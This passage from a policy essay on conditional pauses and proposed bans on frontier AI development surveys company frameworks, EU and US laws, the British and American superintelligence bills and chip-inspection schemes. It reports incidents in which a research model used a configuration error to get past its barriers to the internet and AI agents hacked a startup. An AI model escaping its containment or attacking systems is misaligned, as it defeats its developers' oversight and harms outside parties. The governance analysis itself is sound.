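OpenAI's summer pause came close to the four steps of a conditional pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that an earlier Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company delayed parts of the work while it strengthened them, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. In its tests, the new model refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous one. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests, judged that the refusals and its other safeguards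 were sufficient, and decided when to restart. It did not name a refusal rate that would have prolonged the delay.

The September pause followed a failure of those new protections. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a research model used a configuration error to get around the barriers between it and the internet. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This makes a pause easier to carry out, but someone still has to order it.

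Anthropic's November delay is the closest of the four to restraint, because the company put off creating the new model without an incident forcing it to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next.

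Nine months earlier, Anthropic had said it could not promise to pause alone. The delay is consistent with that, since choosing to pause for six weeks is much easier than promising to pause for as long as necessary. But it shows that a lone pause need not be ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, although one day's trading is poor evidence about the effect of a longer delay.

All of these pauses were at the developers' discretion, so outsiders could not have known beforehand what would trigger one or how long it would last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), welcomed the summer pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Amodei's latest promise is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he considers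 a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. This promise is not predictable in Adler's sense, because Amodei names no test result that would lead Anthropic to that belief.

### Promises by other developers

Other leading companies have promised to stop in some circumstances. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for halting further development of a model at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model reached a warning threshold too early. Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk.

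OpenAI's promise had an exception much like Anthropic's. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework attached conditions, including a public announcement and a finding that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which is again a test of marginal risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes a vice president, Amelia Glaese, as saying that researchers could not proceed with training runs until these met the new requirements, however long that took.

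OpenAI now wants the whole industry to make such promises together. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) describes a November proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. In terms of the two-developer example, OpenAI paused while its rivals continued, and it wants an agreement under which everyone pauses.

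Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. It is calculated from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely continuations. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can forecast loss well from small training runs, so they could tell before training whether a planned model would cross the limit, and stop before the hazard exists.

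Perplexity is a less direct measure of danger, though. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its agents became more dangerous. Pachocki would add other measurements, which would probably be harder to forecast. Developers would also need to measure perplexity on the same text and let someone check the results. Even then, a company could leave a voluntary agreement when it became inconvenient, much as Anthropic rewrote its own policy.

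## Where do AI laws and proposed laws forbid development?

Laws can bind developers that would leave a voluntary agreement, but legislatures have so far rarely used them to forbid AI development. The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York impose duties on companies that train powerful models but do not limit how powerful those models can be. Bans on building particular kinds of AI system exist only as proposals.

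### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines bans with risk management. Article 5 forbids certain practices outright. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use it to predict, purely from a personality profile, that someone will commit a crime. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

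Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans selling and using AI systems for certain purposes. Nobody has to prove that a particular banned system is dangerous, because the legislature has already decided that for the whole category. But the technology itself mostly stays legal, so software that reads emotions is illegal in an office and may be legal in a video game. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a system reaches the market.

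Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and must judge the residual risk "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable, and most providers make that judgement themselves. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

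Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from development, to report serious incidents and to protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them and to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is the closest EU rules come to a conditional pause. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they have set in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

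### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but the law gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

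SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. If a developer's framework says it will pause at some threshold, California can fine it for continuing. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also leave its more demanding promises out of the framework. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

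New York's RAISE Act came closer to a prohibition. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

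The US government has halted AI models without a law written for that purpose. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, also called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle but objects that officials have published no criteria or deadlines, so developers cannot know what they must prove and the public cannot tell whether a release means the model passed.

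### Four proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, which Carlsmith calls the brakes, but didn't specify when to use it. Four other proposals do. They are, in rough order of how much they forbid, a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, an open statement on superintelligence, a British bill and an American one.

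| Proposal | What triggers the restriction | Who must prove what | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Unacceptable risk, or new capabilities without matching safety improvements | Developers assess their risks; outside testers and a regulator check them | Better safeguards, or the end of a waiting period |
| Statement on Superintelligence | An attempt to build superintelligence | Those who want to build it must convince scientists and the public | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
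| British bill | Work towards a system that could overpower the state | Prosecutors must prove intent or recklessness, with the help of a presumption | Repeal |
| American bill | Superintelligence or its warning signs; for a temporary pause, any of the most advanced AI | Developers must submit plans before development and win approval before release | Repeal for the ban; new federal safety rules for the pause |

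### Amodei's plan

Amodei supported the California and New York laws when he thought the risks were too unclear for rules more precise than transparency requirements. By June 2026 he no longer considered transparency enough, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. Anthropic then proposed that a government agency have the power to block dangerous models. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

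His November plan would apply restraint earlier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, much as supervisors do at banks.

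The plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one, except for safety work. Suppose researchers using the current model need 100 days to build a successor, and a new model would let them work s times as fast. A wait of w days then delays the successor by

w(1 − 1/s) days

if w is no more than 100. With a 90-day wait, the delay is 45 days if the new model doubles the speed of research and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows development most when AI would accelerate it most.

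However, the rule has a gap. Once a model that has completed its wait can produce a successor in 10 days, the company could use it to build nine more models, one after another, during the next 90-day wait. This would obey the rule because none of the nine would have helped to build another. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait. He would also have an agency set capability thresholds that developers could cross only with matching improvements in safety. He proposes no values for those thresholds, so the most important acceptance criterion is still missing.

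Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they are good enough. He expects that a developer could easily meet the requirements as written if it were willing to ignore their purpose. The power to block training partly addresses this concern, provided the regulator can reach its own conclusion rather than just check that the company has filed one. The plan is an essay that nobody has yet introduced as a bill.

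### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, lists signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

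The statement has no legal force and does not specify how to measure consensus or support. But its two conditions separate two questions that Amodei's plan leaves to one agency. Scientists can judge how likely a system is to escape control, while the public decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking. A system could meet the first condition but fail the second if people did not want superintelligence even at low risk.

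Requiring consensus also makes the ban hard to lift. A regulator can approve a system even if a third of the experts object, but few people would call that a broad consensus. The requirement protects the public if the objectors are right, but if they are wrong, a minority could prolong the ban for years.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would make it a crime to deliberately develop a superintelligence or recklessly risk developing one. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

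Because nobody can wait for a superintelligence to exist before banning it, the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources**, beginning with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what.
- **Skills**, meaning the ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology independently. Developers would have to take set precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data.
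- **Accelerants**, beginning with AI that carries out AI research without a person approving its aims and methods before each main stage. The draft would ban this work outright.

The draft could apply to the pathogen model. It treats a system as acting independently even if a person carries out the physical steps at its direction, so a model that guided a novice through making a biological weapon would have one of the listed skills. If training materially improved that skill, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help someone develop a superintelligence. The company would be guilty if it ignored that risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable developer would not have.

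A court deciding whether the company was reckless would have to consider any extra precautions it had taken, except those meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than prevent its creation. The draft would make this distinction between risk management and restraint part of criminal law. Neither the hope of benefits nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence for intentional development.

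The draft still uses risk management for the precursor skills. Before setting precautions, the government would have to tell Parliament which dangers the precautions address, how they are supposed to work and why they restrict no more than necessary. It would have to review this assessment at least every six months, but no comparable review could lift the ban on superintelligence. Ministers could also order a developer to stop some of its work for up to six months if a skill was becoming dangerous, and could renew the order. They would need evidence of the danger but would not have to show that the developer had broken the law.

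More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament scheduled its main debate on the bill for 13 November. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government does not consider a ban the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

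### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

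The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban would cover models already on the market. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, and almost any capable chatbot can deceive someone if a user tells it to. The department would have to decide how much of each ability counts, so the ban could be narrow or very broad.

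The condition for ending the pause is also unusual because it depends on officials finishing their rules, not directly on evidence that AI has become safer. A department that took five years to write its rules would prolong the pause by five years, and one run by opponents of the bill could end it quickly with weak rules. Congress could reduce both problems by writing a minimum safety standard and a deadline into the bill.

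The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Defining a system before it exists

Under the US Constitution, judges can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits. A law that threatens developers with prison therefore needs to make clear which systems it forbids.

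Sanders and Casar define the systems their bill covers by comparison with humans, and they have already changed the definition once. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The first definition might therefore have outlawed a product that customers could already use. In the later press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains".

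That wording doesn't specify which humans the model must exceed. A model that beats the average adult in 90 fields out of 100 but beats the best specialist in only 30 exceeds humans in most fields by the first comparison but not by the second. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is clearer, because it describes a system that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. But a system could threaten everyone long before it reached that level, for example if it were extraordinarily good at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at some other tasks.

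The British draft instead defines superintelligence by its ability to seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The American bill has a similar second test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. These definitions describe the actual danger, but nobody can safely confirm that a system meets them, for the reason Cohen and his coauthors gave about testing capable agents.

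Both bills therefore depend on precursors, which regulators can measure but which also occur in harmless work. Training a model to find security flaws so that engineers can repair them probably also makes the model better at attacking. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says a ban would let other AI development continue. That is true of many narrow systems, but the leading general-purpose models already have some of the skills ControlAI's draft restricts.

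Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) would avoid much of this problem by regulating large developers as companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that definitions based on a model's traits or training computation quickly go out of date, partly because a system's abilities depend on more than the model itself. Financial regulators already supervise companies whose products change quickly. Regulating companies suits audits and risk assessments well but does less for a ban, because a supervised company still has to know what it may not build, and a small company outside the rules might eventually build it.

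### Checking compliance across countries

A national ban also doesn't cover work done in other countries. The British draft applies only if a substantial part of the work happens in the United Kingdom, so a developer could avoid it by moving that work abroad. Both bills would therefore require their governments to seek an international ban. Under ControlAI's draft, the treaty should also include inspections and ways to put pressure on countries that refuse to join.

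Inspectors would probably start by checking AI chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check whether their snapshots matched the training the developer had declared.

If a developer uses a share f of its chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors check n chips, the chance that they find at least one of those chips is

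1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 5 per cent, checking 60 chips gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding the forbidden run. This is the 3/p rule again, so inspectors could check a data centre with 100,000 chips by examining a tiny fraction of them. But the calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that inspectors know about every chip. If the run happens in an undeclared data centre, checking the declared ones will never find it.

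Counting chips is also not enough to enforce some proposals. Amodei's waiting period depends on what a company's staff do with a finished model, which inspectors could see only from inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given even friendly evaluators the full "employee-like access" they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An American company would be even less willing to open its records to Chinese officials.

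ControlAI's draft would let British inspectors test a model without the developer watching or recording the tests, so that the developer could not train the model to pass them. This is a sensible precaution against developers, but a rival government is very unlikely to let foreign officials run secret tests on its most valuable system. Negotiators might have to choose between secret tests, which governments would reject, and tests that developers can prepare for.

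Arms control treaties offer examples to follow and to avoid in designing a ban on superintelligence. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a surprise inspection of another. No government did so in the convention's first 25 years, although inspectors routinely visited declared sites. Leaving a ban on superintelligence unchecked would be riskier because a secret AI system, unlike a secret stock of weapons, might act without anyone using it.

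The United States and China are far from agreeing to such inspections. Amodei welcomes their new hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it relies on each government to report honestly. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win, Roll Call reports. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's first pacing plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

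### Lost benefits and regulatory capture

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the American bill as soon as its sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. It wanted safety research to proceed alongside development, and warned that China would not stop just because the United States did.

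The warning about China applies to the bill's pause, which would start before any treaty existed. Those who object that the risks are speculative put the burden of proof on those who want restraint. Restraint would forgo real benefits, but how much is lost depends on how the law defines what it forbids. A rule that stopped only superintelligence would leave today's medical models in use and allow better ones, while a literal ban on every system that could help design a biological weapon might stop some of the most useful.

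David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected to Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a more detailed version of this argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He thinks that only established laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei discusses how to make AI trustworthy but not how to make the officials with power over it trustworthy.

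Amodei would exempt smaller companies, although a newcomer would face the full rules once it caught up. He also says that federal law should let states set stricter rules and should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. But Diario TI cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic sought to override state laws in a draft bill revealed in October, so critics have reason to watch what the company asks for in private.

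Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to licensing than to a ban. When an agency approves models one by one, a company gains each time it persuades the agency to accept a weaker test. A ban that also covers the largest developers gives them much less to gain, unless they can influence its definitions. Someone who distrusts both the companies and their regulators might therefore prefer a simple ban, even though it would stop some harmless systems.

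### Whether states already have a duty to act

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle and on human rights law, which requires states to protect people's lives. On this view, a government that lets its companies build a superintelligence without adequate protection violates international law, even if it has signed no treaty on AI.

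A July 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice gives the argument some support by analogy. The court advised that customary law requires states to take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including harm from private companies they regulate. But scientists have measured climate change for decades, whereas the probability of extinction from AI is unknown. Governments also disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty.

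Even if the duty exists, it requires adequate care without specifying a method. A government could argue that it had met the duty through mandatory testing and the power to block training. To prove that the duty requires a ban, critics would need to show that no such safeguards could reduce the risk enough.
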